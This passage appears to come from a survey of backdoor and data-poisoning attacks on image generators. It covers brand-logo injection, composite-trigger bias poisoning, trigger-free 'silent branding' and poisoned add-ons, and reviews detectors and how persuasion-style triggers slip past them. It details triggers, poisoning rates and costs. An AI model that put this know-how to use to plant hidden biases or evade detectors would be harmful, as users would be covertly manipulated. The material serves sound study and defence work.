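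To make the model draw cats when the user asks for dogs, they trained it on pictures of cats. A frozen, clean denoiser received a noisy cat picture with its true caption and estimated the noise. The denoiser in training received the same noisy picture, but with the trigger in the caption and "dog" in place of "cat". Training reduced the squared difference between the two estimates:

‖ε_new(noisy cat, trigger + "dog" caption) − ε_clean(noisy cat, "cat" caption)‖²

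The altered denoiser learned to respond to a dog caption containing the trigger as the clean denoiser responds to a cat caption. A second term of the same form, using dog pictures with unaltered captions, preserved the altered denoiser's normal behaviour.

The attack worked best with patches, with success rates of 88.5% to 98.8% for the three tested. Swapping a dog for a cat worked in 65.8% of pictures and a motorbike for a bicycle in 73%, while success rates for the three styles ranged from 60.1% to 75.7%. Image quality on clean prompts hardly changed. The clean model scored 12.97 and the backdoored ones 12.75 to 13.44 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures, where lower is better.

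The object backdoor responded to the meaning of a prompt, not just to specific words. Zhai and colleagues had not used the word "puppy" to choose their training captions, but a triggered prompt for a "puppy" still produced a kitten. They found that the trigger most influenced the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog.

They also tried an ordinary phrase, "I love diffusion", as the trigger. At first, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of those words, and they had to train the model on such partial matches to stop it. The patch backdoor survived further training on ordinary data, but it disappeared quickly when that training included captions that began with the trigger. A defender would have to know the trigger to remove the backdoor this way.

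These attacks are of little use for hidden persuasion, because most of the targets are conspicuous and users don't accidentally type Cyrillic letters or invisible characters into English prompts. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert these characters through a malicious tool advertised as improving prompts.

### Putting a logo on the cup

BAGM, an attack by Vice and colleagues, makes an image generator add branding that fits the request: Starbucks for "coffee", McDonald's for "burger" and Coca-Cola for "drink". The team planted these associations at three points in the generator's pipeline.

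Vice and colleagues call the change at the tokenizer the surface attack. A rule in the software looks for the number that stands for "coffee" and inserts the numbers for the brand before it, after it or in its place. The text encoder then processes something like "a cup of Starbucks coffee on a table", and a clean model could have drawn the same picture if the user had typed those words. They concede that an expert could easily find such a rule, though an ordinary user of a packaged application probably wouldn't.

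The shallow attack retrained the text encoder on branded photographs with captions that mention only the everyday word. The numbers for the coffee prompt stay the same, but the encoder now turns them into vectors that lead the unchanged denoiser to draw a Starbucks cup. The deep attack retrained the denoiser on the same kind of material. The vectors still describe an ordinary cup of coffee, but the denoiser has learned to draw such cups with the Starbucks logo.

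An attacker can also alter the vectors passed between the two networks. *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining* (2024), a later paper by Vice, shifts the vectors for a trigger word towards those for another concept, without changing the weights. In its examples, a horse becomes a deer and a car becomes a truck. Larger shifts make the picture match the prompt less closely.

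Vice (2023) published the branded photographs used in the shallow and deep attacks as the *Marketable Foods (MF) Dataset*. The team used a program to collect about 3,000 pictures from the web, then removed any that had no logo, also showed a competing brand or showed the wrong subject, such as a building with a small sign. That left 1,376 pictures: 257 of McDonald's burgers, 618 of Coca-Cola drinks and 501 of Starbucks coffee. Training used 250 of each, so a small collection of ordinary marketing images was enough for the attacks.

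### How often the brand appeared

For each of the three trigger words, Vice and colleagues generated about 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, using prompts from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They then evaluated the pictures with two existing models, CLIP and BLIP. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, and the team used it to sort each picture into one of three classes: the plain subject, the brand or anything else. BLIP writes captions for pictures.

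From these judgements they calculated five measures:

- The classifier's success rate is the share of triggered pictures that CLIP assigned to the brand.
- The captioner's success rate is the share for which BLIP's caption named the brand.
- Robustness is the share that CLIP assigned to either the brand or the plain subject, which shows whether the picture still contains what the user asked for.
- Confidence is the average probability that CLIP gave to the brand.
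- Utility is the average probability, for prompts without a trigger, that the picture matches its prompt.

The first version of the preprint gives these results for Stable Diffusion:

| Attack | Part altered | Classifier's success rate | Captioner's success rate | Robustness | Confidence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Tokenizer output | 45.7% | 10.3% | 83.4% | 48.4% | 100% |
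| Shallow | Text encoder | 87.9% | 39.4% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 89.5% |
| Deep | Denoiser | 75.7% | 25.0% | 92.4% | 72.6% | 92.2% |

The surface attack has perfect utility by design, because its rule does nothing unless the trigger is present. It was also the weakest attack. CLIP detected the brand in fewer than half of the pictures, even though the encoded prompt included the brand's name. Retraining on photographs chosen for their clear logos worked better than adding the name to the text. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that Alpaca followed a hidden instruction more often after poisoned training than when the instruction was in the prompt.

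In the robustness column, 83.4% of the surface attack's pictures counted as either branded (45.7%) or showing an ordinary burger, coffee or drink (37.7%). The remaining 16.6% showed neither, compared with 5.1% for the shallow attack and 7.6% for the deep one. Inserting a brand name into the prompt seems to push the subject out of the picture more often than the two trained attacks do. That matters for stealth because a user who asks for coffee and gets none is more likely to look for a reason.

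The text encoder learned the association quickly but was easily damaged. In a separate test, Vice and colleagues kept training it after the success rate measured by the classifier had levelled off at a little over 80%. Its utility then fell from 98% to 24%, while the success rate measured by the captioner rose only from 36% to 43%. The denoiser needed far more training to reach a comparable success rate, but overtraining damaged it less. Its utility fell only from 97% to 82%, though backgrounds became noisy and objects such as the table disappeared from some pictures.

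Vice and colleagues also ran the shallow attack with meaningless strings as triggers, which made it comparable with earlier work. They replaced prompt words such as "cat" and "tree" with the strings, and the classifier found the brand in 87% of 1,600 pictures. The rate was almost the same when everyday words were the triggers, so the attack on the encoder does not seem to depend on a natural connection between trigger and brand. The connection matters because a user who asked for a cat would be puzzled to get a McDonald's picture.

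### Why the captioner saw fewer brands

The classifier found the brand 2.2 to 4.4 times as often as the captioner did, because the two tools had different tasks. CLIP had only three options, one of which was the brand. If a paper cup has a round green shape on it, "Starbucks" may be the closest of the three even if no logo is legible. BLIP had to generate the name without a list of options. Vice and colleagues limited each caption to the length of the original prompt, so "a cup of coffee on a table" could use up all the available words. They also had BLIP pick the most probable word at each position, and after "a cup of" that word is probably "coffee". BLIP was trained on COCO, whose captions describe everyday scenes and presumably rarely name a company.

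The classifier therefore probably counts too many brands and the captioner too few. The increases that Vice and colleagues report over the unmodified Stable Diffusion support the claim about the classifier, because they imply that it chose the brand for about 14.3% of the unmodified model's pictures. Some of those pictures may have contained real logos, since the model's training data included many Starbucks cups, but others were probably forced choices.

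The revised preprint appears to misstate the increase from the surface attack. It reports a success rate of 47.2%, which *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining* also quotes, and calls this a 2.30-fold rise, but the rise from the 14.3% baseline is about 3.3-fold. The increase alone is about 2.30 times the baseline (3.3 minus 1), so this figure was probably calculated differently from those for the other two attacks. From the same baseline, the shallow attack raised the success rate about 6.1-fold and the deep attack about 5.3-fold.

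Vice and colleagues extended the revised study to two other open generators, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF. Kandinsky uses the same kind of text encoder as Stable Diffusion, while DeepFloyd-IF uses a much larger one from the general language model T5. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Vice and colleagues summarize the attacks on the three generators as increasing the bias by "more than five times the usual". For Stable Diffusion, this fits the two attacks that retrain a network but not the surface attack.

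These results may not carry over to newer generators. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on text encoders targeted older models with a single encoder, and it examines Stable Diffusion 3, which combines several. If an attacker alters only one encoder, the others still pass on an ordinary description of, say, a cup of coffee, which could weaken the effect.

Vice and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as manipulating how users feel about a brand, but none of the five measures involves a person. They measured logos, and did not test whether people noticed the branding or thought better of Starbucks afterwards. BAGM responds to every mention of "coffee", while other attacks use composite triggers or add a logo without any trigger.

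### Bias that enters through the picture

People increasingly ask chat models to edit existing pictures instead of generating new ones. The editor works from both the user's instruction and the picture, and the picture can carry a bias. *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (Sun, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a logo too faint for most people to notice can become plainly visible after an ordinary edit. In one example, a picture of a plate of sushi contains an almost invisible McDonald's logo. When the user asks the editor to change the setting to a sushi restaurant, the edited picture shows a McDonald's logo, although nobody mentioned a brand.

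The editors in this study were two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The attacker had no control over them or over the user's instruction. The editor has no backdoor by the definition used for language models and generators. The attack is closer to indirect prompt injection, except that the picture contains no instruction and only makes the editor more likely to fill in an unspecified detail in a particular way.

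A faint logo hidden in a picture rarely appears in the edited version unless the edit is related to it. Sun and colleagues hid a Mercedes-Benz logo in pictures and asked Gemini to add various objects. The logo appeared in 45% of the edited pictures when the request was for a car, but in only 3% when it was for a laptop. The background had an even larger effect, with the rate for car requests falling from 45% on a plain background to 1% on a detailed one.

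Thirty volunteers judged whether the logos were visible before and after editing. The team tested six marks, including three shapes that were not brands. One of these was the outline of Mount Fuji, meant to steer a request for a snowy mountain towards that shape. At one level of faintness, the volunteers missed 70% to 88% of the marks, depending on the design. Gemini's edits of pictures in which they had noticed nothing showed the attacker's content 46.7 percentage points more often than its edits of unmarked pictures. The increase for individual marks ranged from 25.6 to 93.3 points. Stronger marks generally had more effect, but people also noticed them more often.

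In these tests, the researchers added the marks to finished pictures. They then poisoned an image generator so that the pictures it made contained the marks. This attack changes the generator's weights but not the editor's. A victim would download the generator, make a picture and later take it to a separate editing service. The generator put the mark into 84.2% of its pictures on average, and 48.1% of all its pictures contained the attacker's content after editing.

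In about 64% of the successful attacks, the volunteers had missed the mark before the edit, so the attack was covert in roughly three in ten of all the generator's pictures. Some of the edited pictures would have shown the attacker's content even without an attack, since a clean editor sometimes draws a well-known logo on its own. When the generator had inserted a mark, the volunteers found the attacker's content 39.9 percentage points more often than in the unmarked comparison. Sun and colleagues tested only edits related to the marks, so the rate across all the edits people request would be lower.

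## Slanted images from poisoned training data

BAGM's trained attacks require an attacker who can retrain the generator. A weaker attacker can only add images and captions to a dataset that someone else will use for training. Naseh and colleagues showed that such additions can make a generator include an unrequested detail when a prompt contains a particular pair of ordinary words. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a trigger and made a logo appear in response to all kinds of prompts.

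### A red tie for a writing president

In Naseh and colleagues' main example, the trigger is the words "president" and "writing" appearing together in a prompt. The poisoned model then draws a bald president in a red tie, even though a request for a president writing a letter doesn't specify either detail.

To plant the feature, the attacker needs pictures that show it, with captions that contain both trigger words but don't mention the feature. Such pictures are rare on the web. In LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, 1,005 captions contained both "president" and "writing", and only one of them belonged to a picture of a bald president in a red tie. Another target was Einstein writing in a top hat, and none of the 88 captions with "Einstein" and "writing" belonged to such a picture. Naseh and colleagues therefore generated the pictures with Midjourney, a commercial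 image generator, using prompts written by GPT-4 that named the planted feature. They left the feature out of the captions in the training set.

A model trained on these pairs alone would partly link the red tie to "president" and "writing" separately, rather than only to their combination, because every picture captioned with either word would show the tie. The training set also needs normal pictures whose captions contain only one of the words, such as a president giving a speech or a child writing at a desk. Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned pairs and 400 clean pairs for each word. In that set, the planted feature appears in half the pictures captioned with "president" but in all those captioned with both words. When the team added more clean pairs, prompts with only one of the words produced fewer biased pictures.

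Developers who collect pictures from the web often discard those that don't match their captions, and they can use CLIP's matching score to find them. The creators of LAION-400M, for example, dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. Such a filter catches many cruder attacks, such as labeling pictures of cats as dogs. But the caption about the president is accurate, and though it omits the tie, nearly every caption omits something. The pairs that Naseh and colleagues generated scored 0.33 on average, and about 78% of them passed the threshold.

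That pass rate may be slightly too high. According to the paper's main text, the team removed the words for the planted feature before running the filter, but in the pseudocode the filter runs first. A developer would see only the shortened captions, which describe less of the picture and might score lower.

### How much the bias rates rose

Naseh and colleagues planted six features in two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 2 and the larger SDXL. For each feature, they wrote 300 varied test prompts and generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 6,000. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, then answered a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it showed a top hat. The table gives the share of pictures with the planted feature when the prompt contained both trigger words.

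| Trigger words | Planted feature | Generator | Clean model | Backdoored model | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 52.6 | 5.4 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 59.9 | 8.0 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 36.7 | 3.7 |
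| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 40.5 | 6.9 |

According to the preprint's abstract, the biases increase by 4 to 8 times. That is true for four of the six features, and for the yellow wall if its 3.7-fold increase is rounded up, but the rate for the old person rose only 1.6-fold. The clean model's rate for that feature was already so high that even 100% would have been only a 2.3-fold rise. But the old person also had the smallest increase in percentage points, and its final rate of 68.8% is well below the 80.8% that the team reached with the doctor, so the high starting point can't be the whole explanation.

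Ratios also exaggerate the effect where the clean model's rate was very low. The ratio is highest for the professor, but the rate for the doctor rose by more percentage points.

Comparing a model with its clean copy shows that somebody changed it, but not which of the two produces fairer pictures. In the professor example, the clean SDXL drew a woman in only 8.6% of pictures and the backdoored one in 68.5%, which is closer to an even split. A user who saw both sets might well pick the clean model as the biased one. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could make pictures of some professions more representative.

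The backdoor hardly changed the model's utility. For the president with the red tie, the average match between prompt and picture was 19.7 in the backdoored model and 19.8 in the clean one, and the scores for the other five features also differed by no more than 0.1. On prompts without either trigger word, the two models' bias rates were within 2 points of each other.

The utility score shows that the picture still contains a president who is writing, but it barely reflects the tie, because the prompt doesn't mention one. Naseh and colleagues argue that users tend to overlook other details as long as a picture contains everything they asked for. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on users, and they leave the effect on people's beliefs to future work.

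### How far to trust these rates

The preprint also reports an average bias rate of about 93% on an easier test. For each feature, the team generated 1,000 pictures from one short prompt, such as "a photo of a president writing a letter". The old person and the dark-skinned doctor appeared every time, and the red tie appeared in 88.6% of the pictures. With the 300 varied prompts, the average over the six features was about 63%.

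Even the results on varied prompts may overstate how well the attack works. Naseh and colleagues wanted to take these prompts from two large collections written by real users, one covering 14 million generated pictures. They found too few that contained both trigger words, so they used GPT-4 to write all of them. GPT-4 had also written the prompts for the poisoned pictures, so the two sets are probably more like each other than like what people type.

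The shortage of real prompts also suggests that the attack would do limited harm. "President" and "writing" are both common words, but if hardly any of the millions of prompts searched contain both, few users would ever trigger this backdoor. An attacker could choose a more common pair, but a tester would then be more likely to come across it.

The automatic judge, LLaVA-1.5, seems reliable for the two features that the team checked against human judgements of the same 500 pictures. For skin colour, LLaVA-1.5 and people agreed on 97.6% of the pictures. For the top hat, they disagreed on almost one picture in ten, but both found a hat in exactly 73.4% because the disagreements were split equally in both directions. The team did not report such a check for the other features. The weakest result depends on judging whether a person looks old, which is more subjective than whether there is a hat.

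### When only one of the words appears

If the composite trigger worked perfectly, a backdoored model given a prompt with only one of the trigger words would produce the same pictures as a clean model. The table shows how far the backdoored models fell short of that. Each cell gives the clean model's bias rate, then the backdoored model's.

| Planted feature | First word alone | Second word alone |
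|---|---|---|
| Bald, with a red tie | president: 8.5% → 18.6% | writing: 0.3% → 1.0% |
| Old person | Chinese: 32.1% → 42.6% | eating: 23.1% → 29.8% |
| Woman | professor: 14.7% → 59.7% | cinematic: 15.8% → 37.9% |
| Yellow wall | president: 19.4% → 20.4% | writing: 20.4% → 22.9% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | doctor: 16.6% → 33.9% | reading: 9.8% → 31.1% |
| Top hat | Einstein: 7.8% → 13.4% | writing: 5.4% → 6.4% |

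The yellow wall alone barely triggered the bias, while "professor" alone produced a woman almost as often as the full trigger did. In that case, the attacker has in effect planted a one-word trigger. This removes much of a composite trigger's protection against detection, because a tester could find the bias by trying single words instead of pairs. The tester would still need a clean copy of the model for comparison, since a model that draws 59.7% of its professors as women doesn't look suspicious by itself.

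Leakage can also affect pictures unrelated to the attacker's target. The attack on "doctor" and "reading" roughly tripled the share of dark-skinned people in pictures generated from prompts that mentioned only reading.

Naseh and colleagues don't know why some words leak more than others. They varied the number of poisoned pairs from 50 to 1,600 and found that more pairs strengthened the backdoor but also increased the leakage, though more slowly.

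### Dilution, retraining and cost

An attacker who leaves poisoned pictures on the web can't control how much other data the developer collects. Naseh and colleagues mixed their examples into training sets of 10,000 to 200,000 pictures and repeated the attacks on the doctor and on Einstein. In the largest set, the 400 poisoned pictures made up only 0.2% of the data, but the bias rate was still well above the clean model's. The attacker also added 800 clean pictures with one trigger word, which brought the attacker's total share to 0.6%.

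All of these experiments fine-tuned a generator that had already been trained. Training one from scratch takes far more data, and the same 400 pictures would be 0.0001% of a set of 400 million. Souly and colleagues found that when they pretrained language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, but Naseh and colleagues' experiments don't show whether this is also true of image generators.

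The team also trained the same two backdoored models further on 5,000 to 50,000 clean pictures. The bias rate fell as the number of clean pictures grew, but it stayed above the clean model's rate even at 50,000.

The poisoned pictures are cheap to make. In the preprint, Naseh and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 500 Midjourney generations to get 400 usable pictures. These would cost $10 to $15, plus $2.80 for GPT-4's prompts, for a total of $12.80 to $17.80. The published version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), puts the total at $10 to $15. The preprint's calculation leaves out the 800 clean pictures, but an attacker who bought those in the same way would still pay less than $60 in total. It also leaves out the cost of computing for the fine-tuning, which only matters if the attacker trains the model instead of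 waiting for somebody else to do it.

### A logo that needs no trigger

Jang and colleagues first observed that image generators can memorise an object that recurs in their training images. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated with the fine-tuned model, whatever the prompt, including "a cozy campfire scene".

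This happens because a denoiser learns to estimate noise, and it does so more accurately when it can predict what the picture contains. In the attack on the president, the words "president" and "writing" predict a red tie, so the model links the tie to those words. No word in the captions predicts the toy, but the toy is in every picture. The model can reduce its errors by always predicting a toy, so it also draws one when it generates a new picture from noise. People who personalise a generator with a few photographs of their dog sometimes find, for the same reason, that the sofa in the photographs appears behind the dog in every new picture.

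In Jang and colleagues' scenario, a company wants exposure for a new logo, so the attacker adds the logo to a collection of attractive pictures and shares the collection online. Someone downloads it to improve their own generator. Later, when prompted for a backpack on a sunny hill, the generator produces one with the company's logo on it. The researchers automated the editing, which leaves the captions unchanged, so that the logo matches the style of each picture and appears where one might expect it, such as on a bag or a shirt.

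They tested this in two settings. One used varied, high-quality Midjourney pictures, of the kind a user might choose to make a generator follow prompts better. The other used tarot cards, for a user who wants to copy an artistic style. The table shows how often the logo appeared in pictures from unrelated prompts, averaged over eight invented logos with 100 pictures per logo.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Logo rate, varied pictures | Logo rate, tarot cards |
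|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The logo appeared in generated images roughly half as often as in the training images. An attacker therefore needs to control a large part of the training data, whereas 0.2% was enough for Naseh and colleagues. The attack also requires long training. When every training picture contained the logo, it first appeared after about 10 passes through the varied pictures and 28 through the tarot cards. When only a quarter of the pictures contained it, this took 28 and 82 passes, respectively. A user who stopped training earlier might get a generator with no visible branding.

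With a trigger, the attack needs far fewer poisoned pictures. Jang and colleagues tried the phrase "4K, high quality", which people often add to a prompt in the hope of a better picture. When 5% of the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 45.5% of the outputs, about as often as it did without a trigger when every training picture contained it. With "backpack" as the trigger, the rate at 5% was 48.5%. When only 1% of the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in no more than 8.5% of the outputs with either trigger. To people who type "4K, high quality" out of habit, the logo would seem to appear for no reason.

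The results so far are for SDXL, but the attack also worked on an older version of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, a newer generator with a different architecture. When every training picture contained the logo, FLUX produced it in 23.9% of the varied pictures and 33.9% of the tarot cards. Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the generators by these rates because the generators differ in resolution as well as design. FLUX's logos were clearer and blended in better.

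A clean model would rarely produce the eight logos, because nobody had seen them before, so the baseline is less of a problem here than it is for McDonald's or Starbucks. The detection software could still mistake a similar shape for a logo. Jang and colleagues therefore showed people and GPT-4o each logo alongside the pictures in which the software had found it, and both generally confirmed the detections. The researchers did not include pictures in which the software had found no logo in this check, and they note that it can miss heavily stylised logos.

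### Who would notice the logo

Someone who inspects the training pictures is unlikely to find anything wrong. Jang and colleagues asked people to judge whether pictures were suitable for training and to mark any that looked manipulated. Each person saw 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo blended in, and 25 untouched ones. They rejected between 0.5% and 1.5% of each kind, but easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted at random positions. GPT-4o rejected about 6% of the pictures with blended logos and nearly as many of the untouched ones.

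The attack's weakness is that it repeats the same logo across pictures. When the researchers gave GPT-4o several pictures and asked about them as a set, it could identify the repeated logo and then find it in other pictures. They consider this the more promising defence but found it expensive to run on a large collection.

The generator also made tarot-style pictures about as well as one trained on the original pictures. Its pictures scored 0.313 instead of 0.314 for matching the prompt, and 0.872 instead of 0.880 for similarity to the tarot style.

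A generator trained on images from a poisoned generator can also learn to add the logo. In four trials, Jang and colleagues trained a second generator on the first one's output. The share of images with the logo fell only a little in three trials, for example from 51% to 43%. In the fourth, it fell from 18% to 7%. A logo that is already common in a generator's output could therefore spread to other models without further work by the attacker.

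### Why this is not a backdoor

Jang and colleagues say their attack is not a backdoor because a backdoor requires access to the model's weights or to the software around it. By that test, the red tie wouldn't be a backdoor either, because Naseh and colleagues planted it through training data. The more useful difference is the trigger. A backdoor stays hidden because the model behaves normally on every prompt that lacks the trigger. Silent branding has no trigger, so the logo can appear on any prompt and the model has no normal behaviour to hide it.

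To detect this attack, a defender doesn't have to guess a trigger, and a few pictures may be enough. If each picture has a 45% chance of containing the logo, the chance of seeing none in ten pictures is about 0.3%. At the lowest rate in the experiments, 10.5%, it is about one in three. But the defender also has to realise that the small mark on the backpack is an advertisement. A red tie or a Starbucks cup means something to most people, but an unknown company's logo could pass for decoration.

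That anonymity should also limit what the attacker gains at first. Jang and colleagues expect people who see the logo repeatedly to come to like the brand. They base this on psychological research on the mere-exposure effect, but they did not measure anyone's opinion of a logo.

### Accurate captions and other people's labels

Researchers call an attack "clean-label" if a person checking the poisoned examples would accept every label as correct. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the first such backdoor for image generators and reports high success with little loss of utility. Naseh and colleagues' captions were already accurate in the ordinary sense, so the new attack is less of an advance for hidden persuasion than it may seem. It matters more for attackers who want harmful or inappropriate pictures, because earlier attacks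 of that kind mostly used captions that didn't match the images, which a careful check of the data could catch.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is also falling, at least for conspicuous targets. In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90% for target pictures fixed in advance, using ten poisoned examples.

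Besides captioned pictures, outsiders can contribute preference data, which some developers use to tune image generators, as they do with chat models. An annotator picks the better of two pictures made for the same prompt, a second model learns to predict these choices, and the generator then learns to produce pictures that the second model scores highly. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) considers an attacker who poisons this data so that a semantic trigger makes the generator include a concept the attacker chose. The attacker submits both the pictures and the choices in one version of the attack, and only the pictures in the other, where honest annotators choose between them.

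In the second version, a developer cannot rely on trusted labellers as a safeguard, but the attacker has to know more. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the scoring model's design and has white-box access to the open model, such as CLIP, on which the developer built it.

### Backdoors from a handful of pictures

Personalisation lets a user teach an image generator a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, used it to plant backdoors by pairing a phrase with photographs of something else. In their opening example, the generator learns the phrase "beautiful car" from pictures of a chow chow. It then draws the dog when a prompt contains that phrase and an ordinary car when the prompt contains only "car". The attack took only four to six pictures and a few minutes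 of training.

The result depended heavily on the personalisation method. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the generator's vocabulary and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Backdoors planted this way worked in 99.3% of pictures on average, and prompts without the trigger gave the same results as before. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser. Its success rates ranged from 44% to 100%, and it badly damaged the generator. After the attack, a request for a fridge produced a recognisable fridge 6% of the time on average, compared with 94% in the clean model.

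Huang and colleagues compare their 99.3% success rate with 69.4% for BadT2I, the attack by Zhai and colleagues. The 69.4% is exactly the average of the success rates Zhai and colleagues reported for their two object swaps, so it probably comes from their paper and not from a new test under the same conditions. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

These backdoors fail when too few of the training pictures show the attacker's target. With Textual Inversion, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time when two of the six pictures showed the dog and the rest showed cars, but at least 98% of the time when five showed the dog. An outsider who slips a picture or two into someone else's set would achieve almost nothing, so Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who does the training and then publishes the model. Personalisation reduces the effort this takes. An attacker no longer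 needs hundreds of examples, which makes it practical to plant many backdoors instead of one.

Later work uses the same method for persuasion, inserting brand logos rather than replacing a car with a dog. *Customization under Fire* (2026) concerns LoRAs, small add-on files that people share online to give a generator a new style or subject. In one scenario, a poisoned add-on puts a company's logo, such as Nike's, into pictures whenever the prompt mentions "sports". Users would install the add-on for some other purpose, and its popularity would determine how many people saw the logo.

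*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) examines complete models and the public rankings people use to choose them. Its poisoned image generator adds a Nike logo when the prompt contains "boy". Like the attack by Naseh and colleagues, this one deletes the mention of the logo from the training captions, but its trigger is a single word that is common in ordinary prompts. The brand therefore gets much more exposure than it would with "president" and "writing", but the backdoor is also easier to find.

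## Detecting backdoors in image generators

Naseh and colleagues had a clean copy of their generator for comparison and knew which two words to type, so they could show that it drew too many red ties. Someone who checks a downloaded model usually lacks both the clean copy and the trigger words. Most published detectors don't require knowing the trigger in advance, because they screen prompts while the generator is in use. They estimate whether each prompt contains a trigger, and the service can refuse prompts that appear to. This helps against hidden persuasion in one respect, because ordinary users type the triggers themselves, so the triggers reach the detector. However, researchers have mostly tested these detectors on conspicuous changes, such as dogs that become cats.

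Each detector gives a prompt a suspicion score. Detectors are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%. A detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes in use, because its error rate also depends on the score at which it is set to raise an alarm.

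### Odd attention patterns

Cross-attention is the part of the denoiser that connects the prompt to the picture. It produces a map for each word, showing how strongly the word influences each region. In a picture of a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog appears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. They reason that the trigger has to suppress those words to force the attacker's content into the picture.

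T2IShield needs white-box access to read the maps. It averages each word's map over 50 denoising steps and measures how much the maps differ from one another:

F = (1/L) · (‖M₁ − M̄‖ + … + ‖M_L − M̄‖)

Here L is the number of tokens in the prompt, M₁ to M_L are the tokens' maps, M̄ is the average map, and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two maps. If F is below 2.5, the maps are suspiciously alike and T2IShield flags the prompt. A second version compares the maps in more detail, but it needs labelled examples of triggered prompts for training.

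The simple version caught 97.8% of prompts containing the lookalike characters from *Rickrolling the Artist*, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct. It caught 95.8% of triggered prompts for VillanDiffusion, an attack that alters the denoiser, but only 66.1% of its alarms for that attack were correct. The trained version raised the share of correct alarms to 80.2%.

T2IShield can also search a suspicious prompt for the trigger, which a defender could then try to erase. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half and repeats this with the half whose picture resembles the original. A composite trigger would probably defeat this search, because if "president" ended up in one half and "writing" in the other, neither half would activate the backdoor.

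A persuasion backdoor may also lack this attention pattern. Adding a red tie leaves the president and the letter in the image, so the trigger has little to suppress. Two other detectors use attention differently. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks the attention maps from step to step instead of averaging them, and *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025) checks whether a word's attention fits its meaning.

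### Pictures that stay alike

Users of a website can't see the image generator's attention maps. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a black-box detector that needs only prompts and pictures. It adds unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man", to the user's prompt and generates a picture from each version. The additions should change the picture considerably if the prompt is clean, but very little if it contains a trigger that always produces the same picture.

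An image encoder such as CLIP turns the M pictures into vectors, and UFID adds up the similarity of every pair:

score = (sum of sim(yₘ, yₙ) over all pairs) / (M · (M − 1))

The defender sets a threshold using a few clean prompts and treats a score above it as a sign of a backdoor. In Guan and colleagues' own tests, the AUROC was 94% to 96% for VillanDiffusion and 81% to 82% for the personalisation attack by Huang and colleagues.

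UFID depends on triggered pictures being more alike than clean ones. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the attacker's pictures are as varied as ordinary ones, as they are with a brand backdoor. If one picture shows a coffee cup on a desk and another shows a cup in a snowy park, a small logo on both cups barely affects the pictures' overall similarity.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.945 when VillanDiffusion produced a fixed picture, compared with 0.817 for clean prompts. When BadT2I replaced dogs with cats, the average was 0.757, compared with 0.748. If replacing the main subject of a picture changes the similarity so little, adding a logo will hardly change it.

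### Unusual neuron activity early in denoising

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaviDet*, developed a white-box detector that measures activity in the network's neurons. The published version, *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025), calls it NaviT2I and reports that triggers cause large changes in neuron activity early in denoising. The detector masks each token in turn and measures how much the activity changes, adjusting for how much the masking changes the prompt's meaning. An invisible character adds no meaning, so a large change in activity when it is masked is suspicious. The threshold again comes from the scores of clean prompts.

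This method has trouble with common words, the triggers that matter most for persuasion. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested NaviT2I on 120 add-ons poisoned with common-word triggers, using the attack from *Customization under Fire*. Even when given a prompt containing the trigger, NaviT2I flagged only 1.7% of the poisoned add-ons, compared with 26.1% of harmless ones. The method from *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* did little better, flagging 3.3% of the poisoned add-ons. A common word is supposed to change the picture, which may be why a strong reaction to one doesn't stand out.

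### Responses to scaled attention

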